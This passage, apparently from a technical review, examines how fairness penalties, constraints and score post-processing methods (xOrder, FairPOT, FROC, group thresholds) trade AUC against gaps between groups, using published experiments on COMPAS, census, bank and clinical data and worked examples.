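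Training cannot maximise this formula directly. A training algorithm makes many small changes to a model, each in whichever direction improves the objective. But AUC counts each pair as either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the count unchanged and gives the algorithm no direction to follow. Vogel and colleagues therefore replace the count with the logistic function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the positive's score minus the negative's. A pair in the right order by 2 points counts as 0.88, a tie as 0.5, and a pair in the wrong order by 2 points as 0.12. Small changes in the scores therefore change the total. They make the same replacement in the AUCs inside the gap.

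They also drop the absolute value and multiply the gap by a number between −1 and 1, which they adjust during training. Every 50 steps, they measure the gap on validation data (cases held back from training) and change the number by 0.01 to shift the penalty towards the group that is ahead.

Repeating the training with different values of λ (here 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10) gives a series of models. Plotting each model's AUC against its gap gives an estimate of the fairness-accuracy frontier.

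The curve can miss models, however finely the office varies λ. Suppose a third model has an AUC of 0.787 and a gap of 0.05. Neither of the two models above beats it on both measures, yet it doesn't have the highest value at any λ. At λ = 0.25 its value is 0.7745, against 0.775 for each of the others, and at any other λ one of them leads it by more. An office willing to accept a gap of 0.05 would therefore miss this model, settle for an AUC of 0.78 and overstate the cost by 0.007. Setting a limit on the gap, as Narasimhan and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

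### Results on four public datasets

Vogel and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on four datasets and chose the fairness measure to suit each task. On COMPAS, they compared everyone's positives with each racial group's negatives. On German, a credit dataset, they compared men's and women's positives with everyone's negatives. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, they equalised the xAUCs of men and women. On Bank, which records whether clients took out a term deposit, they did the same for clients aged 25 to 60 and clients of other ages.

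The table gives the AUC on the test cases, followed by the gap on the chosen measure.

| Data (test cases) | No penalty | AUC penalty | ROC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1,900) | 0.72, gap 0.20 | 0.71, gap 0.00 | 0.70, gap 0.05 |
| Adult (16,300) | 0.91, gap 0.16 | 0.89, gap 0.02 | 0.87, gap 0.07 |
| Bank (9,000) | 0.94, gap 0.13 | 0.93, gap 0.05 | 0.91, gap 0.14 |
| German (300) | 0.76, gap 0.07 | 0.75, gap 0.05 | 0.75, gap 0.07 |

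On COMPAS, closing a gap of 0.20 lowered AUC by 0.01. That loss is close to the standard error, which is about 0.012 for an AUC near 0.72 with 1,900 test cases, although two models tested on the same people share much of that error. The loss on Adult is easier to distinguish from noise. The share of misordered pairs rose from 9% to 11% with the AUC penalty and to 13% with the ROC penalty.

The ROC penalty puts into practice the idea of constraining the curves at selected points. Take the threshold that a quarter of group A's negatives exceed, and find the share of group B's negatives above the same threshold. The penalty grows with the difference between that share and a quarter. Vogel and colleagues apply it at one eighth and one quarter, for negatives and positives separately, in order to align the groups across the top quarter of scores. (Anyone implementing the method should follow these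 definitions, because the sample formulas later in the paper swap positives and negatives.)

On COMPAS without a penalty, 57% of Black non-reoffenders scored above the threshold that a quarter of other non-reoffenders exceeded. The AUC penalty cut this difference from 32 percentage points to 3, and the ROC penalty cut it to 2. For an office that acts on the top quarter of a list like this one, the stricter ROC penalty brought little further benefit and reduced AUC by another 0.01.

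The results on the Adult dataset were different. The AUC penalty nearly closed the xAUC gap, but partly because two differences offset each other. Low-earning men still scored higher than low-earning women, with a difference of 17 points at the quarter mark, while high-earning women now scored higher overall than high-earning men. The difference between high earners at the quarter mark rose from 6 points to 14. The ROC penalty reduced the two differences to 1 and 2 points, so here the additional loss of 0.02 did improve fairness at the thresholds an office might use.

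On Bank, both penalties widened the gap between the groups' positives near the top of the list. At the quarter mark, the gap was 4 points without a penalty, 37 with the AUC penalty and 21 with the ROC penalty, which was supposed to reduce it. The ROC penalty also lowered AUC by 0.03, though it narrowed the gap between the groups' negatives.

The table gives one point per method on each dataset, and the loss at that point depends on the choice of λ. Vogel and colleagues used validation data to choose values that gave what they call "interesting trade-offs", and settled on 0.25 in all but one case.

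### Penalties in hospital and insurance records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested penalties on a much larger scale. Their data came from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), the US insurance-claims database Optum (about 8.1 million) and the intensive care units of a Boston hospital (26,170). The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days of discharge. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex, or age. Some databases lacked some outcomes or attributes, which left 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

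For each combination they trained neural networks to minimise

prediction error + λ × penalty

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the actual outcomes. The six penalties were two versions each of demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. One version compares groups' average predictions, and the other compares the whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that, in the form used here, is zero only if two distributions are identical. With ten values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10, there were 1,500 penalised settings in total.

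Without a penalty, the model for readmission to Stanford's hospitals served some groups much better than others:

| Group | AUC within the group |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.66 |
| White | 0.71 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 |
| Asian | 0.78 |
| Other | 0.80 |

As λ rose, the penalties for equalised odds and equal opportunity steadily lowered performance within groups, a decline that Pfohl and colleagues describe as "nearly-universal". Cross-group AUCs mostly fell too. The predictions also became less well calibrated, meaning that a predicted risk of 10% corresponded less closely to an outcome in 10% of patients.

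Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. Some barely changed performance, and one, at λ = 3.6, raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. This is weak evidence that the penalty improved performance. The test set contained a tenth of the patients, so it would have included about 780 Black patients, of whom only about 45 returned to hospital within 30 days. With so few positives, an AUC of 0.66 has a standard error of roughly 0.045. Pfohl and colleagues averaged over ten trained models, but this does not remove the error, because all ten were tested on the same patients.

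In one case a penalty enlarged the gap it targeted. Pfohl and colleagues penalised violations of equal opportunity between men and women in the readmission model. They measured the violation by the earth mover's distance, the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into another. It rose from 0.0056 without a penalty to 0.0069 at λ = 10, the strongest setting, though both values are small.

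The cause may be that the penalty compared the logarithms of the predictions, while the reported distance compared the predictions themselves. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between risks of 1% and 2% equals the difference between 20% and 40%. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by removing small differences between low-risk patients while larger differences between high-risk patients grow.

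### Closing a gap from above

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group catches up or because the better-served group falls back (*levelling down*). In the extreme case, a model gives everyone the same score, which removes every gap and leaves an AUC of 0.5. Some of the hospital results moved towards this extreme. With age as the attribute, an equal-opportunity penalty at λ = 10 cut the demographic parity violation in the readmission model from 0.041 to 0.001, but Pfohl and colleagues report a "major reduction" in AUC for all age groups as a result.

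A penalty on the gap rewards levelling down as much as it rewards improvement, and the reduction in the penalty can easily exceed the loss in overall AUC. Suppose group B is the better-served group but so small that, as in the earlier example, pairs inside B carry 1% of the weight in overall AUC. Scrambling B's order enough to lower its AUC by 0.10 reduces overall AUC by only 0.001, if the cross-group pairs stay as they were. With λ = 0.25, it also reduces the penalty by 0.025. Training would therefore favour the scrambled order, and an evaluation that reported only overall AUC would show almost no loss of accuracy.

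Cross-group gaps differ from gaps in within-group AUC because a loss for one group can be a gain for the other, as it was when Kallus and Zhou adjusted the COMPAS scores. Scrambling the order of Asian patients lowers their within-group AUC but does not raise that of Black patients.

Some definitions of fairness nevertheless require levelling down. Equalised odds at every threshold requires all groups to have the same ROC curve, and therefore the same within-group AUC. If nothing can raise the AUC of 0.66 for Black patients in the Stanford data, the other groups' AUCs must be lowered to match. A hospital would then predict readmission less accurately for most of its patients and no more accurately for anyone.

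#### Raising the lowest AUC

Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, compute the AUC for each of the four kinds of pair and maximise the lowest. This objective doesn't reward levelling down, because making a better-served group worse doesn't by itself raise the lowest AUC.

They include all four because equality within each type can hide unfairness between the types. In their hiring example, a qualified woman outranks an unqualified woman 80% of the time but an unqualified man only 60% of the time. Likewise, a qualified man outranks an unqualified man 80% of the time and an unqualified woman 60% of the time. The within-group AUCs are therefore equal, and so are the xAUCs, but a qualified woman still does worse against men than against women, which matters most to her if most applicants are men.

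Training alternates between updating the model to reduce a weighted average of the four losses and updating the weights. The second update multiplies the weight on each kind of pair by a factor that grows with its loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This gives the kinds of pair that the model orders worst more influence on the next model update. Each batch includes positives and negatives from both groups, so that a small group is never missing.

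Yang and colleagues compared this method with a penalty on the xAUC gap, modelled on the one from Vogel and colleagues. They averaged results over 25 runs on Adult, Bank, COMPAS and Default, a dataset on missed credit payments. The ratio in the table is the lowest of the four AUCs divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means all four are equal.

| Data | Penalty on xAUC gap | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
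| Adult | AUC 0.894, ratio 0.950 | AUC 0.901, ratio 0.953 |
| Bank | AUC 0.912, ratio 0.836 | AUC 0.907, ratio 0.858 |
| COMPAS | AUC 0.738, ratio 0.939 | AUC 0.741, ratio 0.961 |
| Default | AUC 0.763, ratio 0.952 | AUC 0.767, ratio 0.968 |

Minimax training kept over 99% of the unpenalised model's AUC on Adult and Bank, and slightly exceeded it on COMPAS and Default. A model constrained to make all four AUCs equal achieved similar ratios but lost much more accuracy. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the kind of fairness requirement an office sets affects how much accuracy it loses.

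The comparison favours minimax in two ways. Its training started from the finished unpenalised model, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may explain the gains on COMPAS and Default. The ratio also covers all four AUCs, while the penalty targeted only two.

An accuracy loss is informative only when both models come from the same experiment. On COMPAS, the model trained with the xAUC penalty reached an AUC of 0.738 here, while the penalised model of Vogel and colleagues reached 0.71. On Bank, the xAUC model scored lower, at 0.912 against 0.93. The teams prepared the data differently, and on COMPAS they also defined the groups and the penalty differently. These choices changed AUC by about 0.02 to 0.03, more than most of the losses attributed to fairness.

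#### Acquiring better features

No training objective can help a group if the features contain little information about its members. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, therefore ask which additional feature an organisation should acquire. Their fairAUC procedure finds the group with the lower AUC, adds the feature that would raise that AUC most, retrains the model and repeats. The group with the lower AUC can change between rounds.

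Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and positives average 1.5 points above negatives in group A but only 0.8 points above them in group B. The AUCs are 0.86 and 0.71. Suppose we then add a feature that is independent of the existing score and separates positives from negatives by another 0.8 standard deviations in B, but doesn't help separate them in A. The best combination of the score and the feature raises B's AUC to 0.79 and leaves A's unchanged, which halves the gap from 0.14 to 0.07.

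The calculation needs only the averages and variances of the new feature among positives and negatives, and its covariance with the current score. A data vendor could supply these before the organisation buys the data, which matters because buying every feature from one vendor would have cost more than $15,000 per thousand people.

Fong and colleagues tested fairAUC on synthetic data, COMPAS, records of diabetes patients and features bought from a vendor. Compared with buying whichever feature most improved overall AUC, fairAUC reduced the difference between groups and sacrificed relatively little accuracy. Buying whichever feature most reduced the difference achieved similar fairness but far lower AUC, because a feature that is useless for both groups can keep them equal.

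The method shifts the burden to the organisation, which pays for the data, and to the people it scores, who give up more information, possibly including their spending habits or social networks. A bank's customers might accept this in return for a better chance of a loan, but a benefits office would find it harder to justify to claimants under suspicion.

### How much of the loss comes from the training method

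If the unpenalised model is close to the best available, the accuracy lost by adding the penalty is an upper limit on the loss the constraint requires, because a better training method might reach the same level of fairness with a smaller loss. If the unpenalised model is poor, the measured loss is not an upper limit, because the best model might lose more accuracy under the same constraint.

Much of the loss in the hospital results appears to have been avoidable. The models of Pfohl and colleagues included race, ethnicity, sex and age as features. A model with that information can satisfy demographic parity by rescaling each group's scores, as the percentile ranking does, which leaves every within-group AUC unchanged. It can satisfy equal opportunity in the same way, except that only the score distributions of the positives have to match. Neither definition therefore requires the decline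 that Pfohl and colleagues found within almost every group. Overall AUC and calibration may still get worse. Equalised odds can require a lower AUC within some groups, but the training caused the rest of the within-group decline.

The experiment also gave the unpenalised models an advantage. Pfohl and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of network and training settings, picked the best one for the unpenalised model and kept it for all the penalised models, though it may not have suited their objectives. They acknowledge that penalties could exaggerate the trade-off, and suggest that methods which impose fairness as a constraint might achieve it with less loss of accuracy.

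*Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2023) maximises AUC while keeping the gap between groups below a cap κ, then lowers κ step by step to trace the trade-off between AUC and fairness. The paper compares this method with another constrained method, a correlation penalty and adjusting scores after training, using linear models and small neural networks on income, bank and COMPAS data. Its method generally gave the best trade-offs as long as κ was not too small. In those cases, the other methods lost more accuracy than necessary, since the data, type of model and target were the same.

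But with a strict cap, the new method did worse on the bank data. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the smooth function that stands in for AUC. Such a function can differ between groups even when their AUCs are equal. Suppose every positive in group A outscores every negative in A by 3 points, while in group B the margin is always half a point. Both AUCs are 1, but applying the logistic function to these margins gives 0.95 for A and 0.62 for B. A penalty based on it therefore pushes training to close a gap of 0.33 that doesn't exist in the ranking.

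Yao and colleagues use a squared function, c₁(d − c₂)², which can distort the ranking in another way. With both constants set to 1, a positive that leads a negative by 3 points incurs the same loss as one that trails by 1. They chose this function for its speed. The average squared difference over all pairs depends only on the mean and variance of the scores on each side, so with 5,000 positives and 36,000 negatives, a computer can process 41,000 scores instead of 180 million pairs. But the squared version of the gap differs from the real one, so they had to set a very small κ to bring the real gap down to the target. They conclude that this probably restricted the model more than the target required, and so lowered its AUC.

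Researchers can check whether training has found the best fair score only on simulated data. Vogel and colleagues simulate a case simple enough to check, in which each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of being positive equals x₂ for the 85% of people in the majority group and x₁ for the rest. The score must have the form c·x₁ + (1 − c)·x₂, with the same c for everyone. Over 100 runs, training without a penalty gave an average AUC of 0.79 and a gap of 0.28 between the within-group AUCs. With the penalty, the gap disappeared and AUC fell to 0.73.

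These figures match the best that scores of this form can achieve, so the loss of 0.06 here is real and not due to poor training. Raising c helps the minority and hurts the majority. Minimax training would not avoid the loss, because the lowest AUC is highest when c is one half, and the penalty already selects that score.

But the cost exists only because the score must use the same c for everyone. If the score can use x₂ for the majority and x₁ for the minority, it equals each person's true probability of being positive. Its AUC is then 5/6, or about 0.83, in both groups and overall. The gap is zero, and the score is more accurate than the unpenalised one.

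## Experiments that adjust finished scores

In the last simulation, fairness no longer reduced accuracy once the score could treat the two groups differently. Post-processing adjusts the finished scores differently for each group. It does not change the trained model, so an office can use it to correct the scores from a model that it bought from a vendor and cannot retrain.

### What each repair changes

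The simplest repair is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the eight claims, a threshold of 0.65 for A and 0.45 for B flags every fraudulent claim and no honest ones. The scores don't change, so their AUC is still 15/16, and an office that reported only AUC would see no improvement. If the office instead added 0.2 to every B score and used 0.65 for everyone, it would open the same investigations, but the AUC would be 1. Whether the repair changes AUC therefore depends on how the office carries it out.

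The other repairs change the scores themselves, and so can change pooled AUC (the AUC of the whole list).

| Repair | Order within each group | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Common score distribution | Unchanged | Can rise or fall |
| Reordering across groups (xOrder) | Unchanged | Can rise or fall |
| Bringing ROC curves together (FROC) | Partly random in the better-served group | Usually falls |

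### Moving groups to a common distribution

*Optimal transport* is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For scores, the plan with the least movement matches people by rank, so the top tenth of one group gets the scores of the top tenth of the other. A common variant moves both groups to a distribution halfway between them, called the Wasserstein barycentre. If the median score is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the groups have equal weight, both medians become 0.5.

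The choice of target distribution does not affect AUC, because moving A's scores to B's distribution, B's to A's, or both to a distribution in between produces the same order. That order is the percentile ranking derived earlier for demographic parity.

Experiments often move scores only part of the way to the barycentre. Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration*, adjusted the scores of programs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. They replaced each pair's score with a weighted average of its original score and its barycentre score, and searched for the weight that most reduced the gap in true or false positive rates, averaged over all thresholds.

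They tested four matching programs on four datasets. AUC fell in six of the 16 combinations, by at most 0.024, rose by 0.0001 in one and stayed the same in nine. The xAUC gap widened in seven and narrowed in only two. These three results show the range:

| Program and data | AUC | xAUC gap | Average gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HierGAT, Amazon-Google | 0.9675 → 0.9491 | 0.0041 → 0.0913 | 0.173 → 0.116 |
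| Ditto, Walmart-Amazon | 0.9616 → 0.9379 | 0.0125 → 0.0391 | 0.127 → 0.097 |
| DeepMatcher, Walmart-Amazon | 0.8335 → 0.8334 | 0.0586 → 0.0590 | 0.318 → 0.161 |

Aligning the scores halved DeepMatcher's gap in true positive rates between groups, with almost no loss of AUC. HierGAT's xAUCs were nearly equal before the adjustment, but its true positive rates differed at many thresholds. Aligning its scores narrowed that difference but made the xAUCs less equal. Because an adjustment that improves one fairness measure can worsen another, an office has to choose its measure before adjusting the scores.

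This experiment provides little evidence about groups of people. The minority was Microsoft products in one dataset, printers in another and papers from one journal in a third. Only the fourth dataset used a personal attribute, whether the author list included a woman's name, and the programs showed almost no bias to correct on that dataset.

### Reordering pairs across groups

If only the order of the scores matters, an adjustment can search for the best order directly. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents xOrder, which keeps the order within each group and looks for the way of interleaving the groups that maximises AUC − λ × (xAUC gap), the same objective as in penalised training.

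The choice matters because many orders can be equally fair. Cui and colleagues give an example with nine cases and an initial xAUC gap of 0.75, which two different orders both reduce to zero. One order has an AUC of 0.56 (10 of 18 pairs ranked correctly) and the other has an AUC of 0.83 (15 of 18). A repair based only on the gap could produce the worse order and make the accuracy lost to fairness look much larger than it is.

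Two groups of 50 people, A and B, can interleave in about 10²⁹ ways, too many to try. xOrder instead builds the list from the top, recording the best order of the first i people from A and the first j from B for each i and j. The last person added comes from either A or B, so the program compares two options and keeps the better one. There are only 2,601 combinations of i and j.

This shortcut finds the maximum AUC on the training data when λ is zero. When λ is positive, it may miss the best order, because the final gap depends on the whole list and a partial list that looks worse may lead to a better full list. When λ is very large, the xAUC gap on the training data is at most the larger of 1/(number of A's positives) and 1/(number of B's negatives). With 100 of each, the gap is at most 0.01.

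New cases need scores, so xOrder converts the order back into scores. It leaves A's scores unchanged and spaces B's evenly between the neighbouring A scores. For example, two B cases between A scores of 0.8 and 0.5 receive 0.7 and 0.6. xOrder then scores new cases from B by interpolating the mapping from old to new training scores.

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020), reports tests on COMPAS, Adult, the Framingham heart data and two collections of intensive-care records with 21,139 and 17,402 stays. The methods compared with xOrder included the curve-fitting repair of Kallus and Zhou, a training penalty from Beutel and colleagues, and the constrained training of Narasimhan and colleagues. With linear models, xOrder brought the xAUC gap close to zero on almost every dataset, and at equal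 gaps its AUC was similar to or higher than that of the other methods. The training penalty and the constrained training both failed to reach a small gap on COMPAS and on one of the intensive-care collections.

The comparison slightly favoured post-processing. Cui and colleagues trained the underlying linear model in two ways and reported the post-processing results for whichever version had the higher average AUC, while each method that acted during training used only one of the two ways. They report, however, that xOrder also led when they compared the results for each way of training separately.

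Adjustments learned on training scores can fail on new ones. The Kallus and Zhou adjustment left larger gaps than xOrder on Adult and COMPAS when applied to a boosted model, whose scores were distributed differently in training and testing. When the Adult training set was cut to 5,000 people, xOrder left a gap of 0.01 on the test set, compared with 0.02 for the alternatives.

With three groups, there may be no single disadvantaged group. Suppose group A's scores are 2, 4 and 9, group B's are 1, 6 and 8, and group C's are 3, 5 and 7. A random member of A outscores a random member of B five times in nine, B outscores C just as often, and C outscores A just as often. Cui and colleagues therefore measure the largest gap between any two groups, and propose merging two groups' lists before adding the third.

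### Moving only the top scores

Full alignment changes the score of nearly everyone in a group, including people who were ranked correctly. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the top share λ of the disadvantaged group's scores. Here λ is a proportion of people, not a penalty weight as in the earlier methods. The paper defines the disadvantaged group as the one whose positives less often outrank the other group's negatives.

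The reasoning is that an unfair gap usually arises because group B's positives rank too low. The office does not know who the positives are, but their scores are probably among B's highest. Raising those high scores helps the positives, while raising the rest would mostly lift B's negatives past group A's positives.

In a small example, group A has fraudulent claims scored 0.9 and 0.8 and honest ones scored 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Group B has one fraudulent claim scored 0.5 and honest ones scored 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1. The groups are the same size, so transport gives each B claim the score of the A claim with the same rank.

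| Share moved, λ | Group B's scores | AUC | xAUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.35, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.976 | 0.06 |

Moving one claim corrects the only misordered pair. Moving a second raises an honest claimant to the same level as a fraudulent one from A. The best λ here equals B's base rate only because the model orders B's claims perfectly.

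For new cases, FairPOT interpolates as xOrder does, which creates a steep stretch at the cut-off. With λ at 0.2, a new B claim at 0.475 lies halfway between 0.5, which moved to 0.9, and 0.45, which stayed. Its new score is 0.675, so a difference of 0.05 between two original scores can become a difference of 0.45. (Anyone implementing the method should select the highest scores, as the text describes, because the inequality in the printed formula selects the lowest.)

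#### Results on public and clinical data

Liu and colleagues tested FairPOT on simulated data, on the Bank and COMPAS datasets, and on 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses. They adjusted the scores of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and averaged the results over 20 random splits or resamples. The table gives the AUC before adjustment, alongside that of the best of the eight other kinds of model they tried.

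| Data | Base rates | XGBoost AUC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Aged 25 or under 25.6%, older 11.4% | 0.931 | 0.928 |
| COMPAS | Men 47.3%, women 35.7% | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Autism | Male 3.1%, female 1.0% | 0.773 | 0.716 |
| Simulated | About 30% and 10% | 0.731 | 0.767 |

Liu and colleagues plot AUC against the xAUC gap after repair but give no table of values. On Bank, COMPAS and the simulated data, FairPOT had a higher AUC than xOrder, full alignment and the Kallus and Zhou repair at every level of the gap. On the autism records, it had the highest AUC over most of the range. Liu and colleagues describe the loss of AUC as slight, with gains in some cases.

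Full alignment reached a smaller gap than FairPOT on the autism records but substantially reduced AUC. The formula for demographic parity shows why the loss can be large even when both base rates are very low. With base rates of 3.1% and 1.0% and groups of equal size, a perfect model would lose only 0.003 in AUC, while a model that used only sex would lose 0.13. A substantial loss is therefore unsurprising for a model with an AUC of 0.773, which is far from perfect.

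The size of FairPOT's advantage is uncertain. The curves keep the best points found on the test data, which favours a method with 11 settings over one with a single setting, whereas an office would have to choose λ before seeing the results. xOrder's curve also does not always pass through the original model, which Liu and colleagues count against it. But with λ at zero, xOrder searches for the order with the highest AUC on the training data, so it need not reproduce the original scores.

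FairPOT is faster. On the autism data it took 361 seconds and xOrder took 2,126.

The choice of model had as much effect as many repairs. On COMPAS, switching from XGBoost to gradient boosting would have raised AUC by 0.022 without any fairness adjustment. On the autism records, a random forest had an xAUC gap of about 0.01 before any repair, and most repairs widened it. But its AUC was 0.635, so choosing it for its small gap would lower AUC by 0.138 compared with XGBoost.

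The COMPAS test also shows that the group that is statistically "disadvantaged" may not be the group that is harmed. FairPOT treats women as the disadvantaged group there and moves the scores of the highest-scoring women towards those of the highest-scoring men. A higher score can help a girl get a diagnosis she needs in autism screening, but it can keep a woman in jail when a court uses it. Liu and colleagues state that they define disadvantage without assuming that a high score is good or bad for the person, so whoever uses the method must decide which it is.

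#### When partial AUC rose

The gains were clearest in a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues computed AUC and the xAUC gap only on pairs within the highest-scored 30% of cases, or 10% for the autism records. On Bank, COMPAS and the autism records, partial AUC was higher and the xAUC gap was smaller than with the original XGBoost model across almost the whole curve.

But the model had also changed. Before the repair, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to maximise partial AUC, with XGBoost's scores as an extra feature.

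| Data | Partial AUC, XGBoost | Partial AUC, retrained model before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.755 | 0.758 |
| COMPAS | 0.617 | 0.638 |
| Autism | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Simulated | 0.664 | 0.674 |

On the autism records, retraining raised performance from 0.633 to 0.749 before any scores were adjusted for fairness. The effect of the adjustment is therefore the change from 0.749. A comparison with 0.633 would include the gain from retraining and could hide a loss of up to 0.116.

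This version of partial AUC can also be misleading when two models put different people at the top, because it ignores positives outside the region. A model with only one positive in its top ten scores a perfect 1 if that positive is ranked first, while a model with five positives in its top ten scores less if a few of them are ranked below negatives.

### Bringing the ROC curves together

Equal xAUCs do not guarantee fair decisions at any particular threshold. In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024) aim for fairness at every threshold. At each one, the difference between the groups' true positive rates plus the difference between their false positive rates must be at most ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, the true positive rates could differ by 3 percentage points and the false positive rates by 2.

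Adjusting a group's finished scores cannot raise its ROC curve above the best curve those scores allow, but randomizing some decisions can lower it. FROC therefore leaves the worse-served group's curve unchanged and lowers the other group's curve until the two are close enough.

Suppose that at some threshold the better-served group has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, while the other group has rates of 70% and 20%. With ε = 0.05, the better-served group's true positive rate has to fall to 75%. The office can do this by following the score for a random 91.7% of that group, then flagging 1.7% and clearing 6.7% regardless of score. The false positive rate stays at 20%, because 0.917 × 20% + 1.7% = 20%.

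This method levels down by design. Nobody in the worse-served group gets a more accurate decision, and the office would have to tell some people in the other group that their cases were decided at random. Vummintala and colleagues treat the lower curve as fair and minimise how much the other group loses.

FROC provably loses as little AUC as possible when three conditions hold: the curves consist of straight segments, matching points on the two curves have similar false positive rates, and the upper curve crosses the boundary around each point of the lower one at most twice. If these conditions fail, FROC still produces a fair result but may lose more AUC than necessary. The proof covers only two groups.

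Replacing a smooth curve with straight segments also lowers AUC. The loss is at most uv/(2k), where k is the number of thresholds and u and v are the highest rates at which the true and false positive rates change. If u and v are both at most 2, the loss with 100 thresholds is at most 0.02.

On Adult, with a logistic regression, the largest difference between the men's and women's curves was 0.08. Setting ε to 0.05 reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. Across all their experiments, Vummintala and colleagues report that fairness improved by 7–8% and accuracy fell by at most 2%. The AUC loss they plot shrinks to zero on Adult and COMPAS as ε grows.

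Those accuracy figures are for the most accurate threshold at each ε. An office that can investigate only a few claims will use a different threshold, where the loss could be larger. Vummintala and colleagues also tried CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but the groups' curves were so close before adjustment that the test provides little evidence about the loss of accuracy on images.

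### Eleven thousand models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) used 11,000 models to test whether group thresholds lose more accuracy than necessary. Many researchers had assumed that such a simple method must do so, and had proposed more elaborate ones to improve on it. Hardt was one of the three researchers who proposed group thresholds for equalised odds in 2016.

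Their main data came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people per task. The five tasks were to predict income, employment, health coverage, commuting time and whether someone had moved house. They left out COMPAS because it has known faults, and the German credit dataset because it is small, old and badly encoded.

For each task, they combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. This gave 20 combinations, including the standard models on their own, and they trained each with 50 random settings. They measured unfairness as the largest gap in true or false positive rate between any two of four racial groups.

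They then picked the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of fairness, and varied only its group thresholds. On every task, the resulting frontier matched or beat all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. The same was true when they used only the two largest racial groups, and on a separate health survey.

#### The two errors

Earlier comparisons had often reached a different conclusion for two reasons. The fairness method and the thresholds might be applied to different models, so a better model could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Researchers also usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while allowing the competing method to leave a gap between them.

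*Unprocessing* deals with the problem of different starting models. It keeps the scores of a model trained to be fair and chooses the group thresholds that maximize accuracy, without regard to fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the scores are.

Suppose groups A and B have 100 claims each, with 50 frauds in A and 20 in B. An ordinary model and a fairness-trained model each sort the claims into three bands. The models are equally good on group A and differ slightly on group B.

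| Band | Frauds in A, either model | Frauds in B, ordinary model | Frauds in B, fairness-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Middle | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Low | 1 of 40 | 3 of 70 | 4 of 70 |

The fairness-trained model flags the high and middle bands for investigation in both groups. It classifies 170 of the 200 claims correctly (85%), with true positive rates of 98% in A and 80% in the other group. The ordinary model flags the middle band only in A, where most of those claims are fraudulent. Its accuracy is 89%, and its true positive rates are 98% in A and 50% in the other group. The ordinary model is more accurate but less fair, so neither is clearly better.

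A conventional comparison would now make the ordinary model's error rates exactly equal, which requires random decisions in group A and lowers its accuracy to 84.2%. The fairness-trained model still has an 18-point gap in error rates, so its higher accuracy of 85% doesn't show that it achieves fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Unprocessing the fairness-trained model means no longer investigating the middle band in B, where only 7 of 20 claims are fraudulent. This raises its accuracy to 88%, one point below the ordinary model, so the ordinary model has the better scores. The final step is to adjust the ordinary model's decisions, allowing the same size of gap as the fairness-trained model was allowed. Investigating the high and middle bands in both groups gives the ordinary model an accuracy of 86% and a gap of 13 points, which is a higher accuracy and a smaller gap than the fairness-trained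 model had before unprocessing.

| Model and thresholds | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, most accurate | 89% | 48 points |
| Fairness-trained, unprocessed | 88% | 53 points |
| Ordinary, relaxed thresholds | 86% | 13 points |
| Fairness-trained, as delivered | 85% | 18 points |
| Ordinary, exact equality | 84.2% | 0 points |

#### How far the result reaches

Fairness-aware training can still be useful despite this finding. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method found better risk estimates, and suggest that the extra computation may be one reason. One of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. These results support searching widely for the most accurate scores, including among fairness-trained models, and setting the thresholds afterwards.

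Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that group thresholds are close to optimal if the original predictions are close to the best possible in squared error. Boosted trees probably come close to the best possible predictions on census tables. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do poorly, but Cruz and Hardt conclude that such cases did not arise in their data. They did not test images or text, where a model's predictions may be much further from the best possible.

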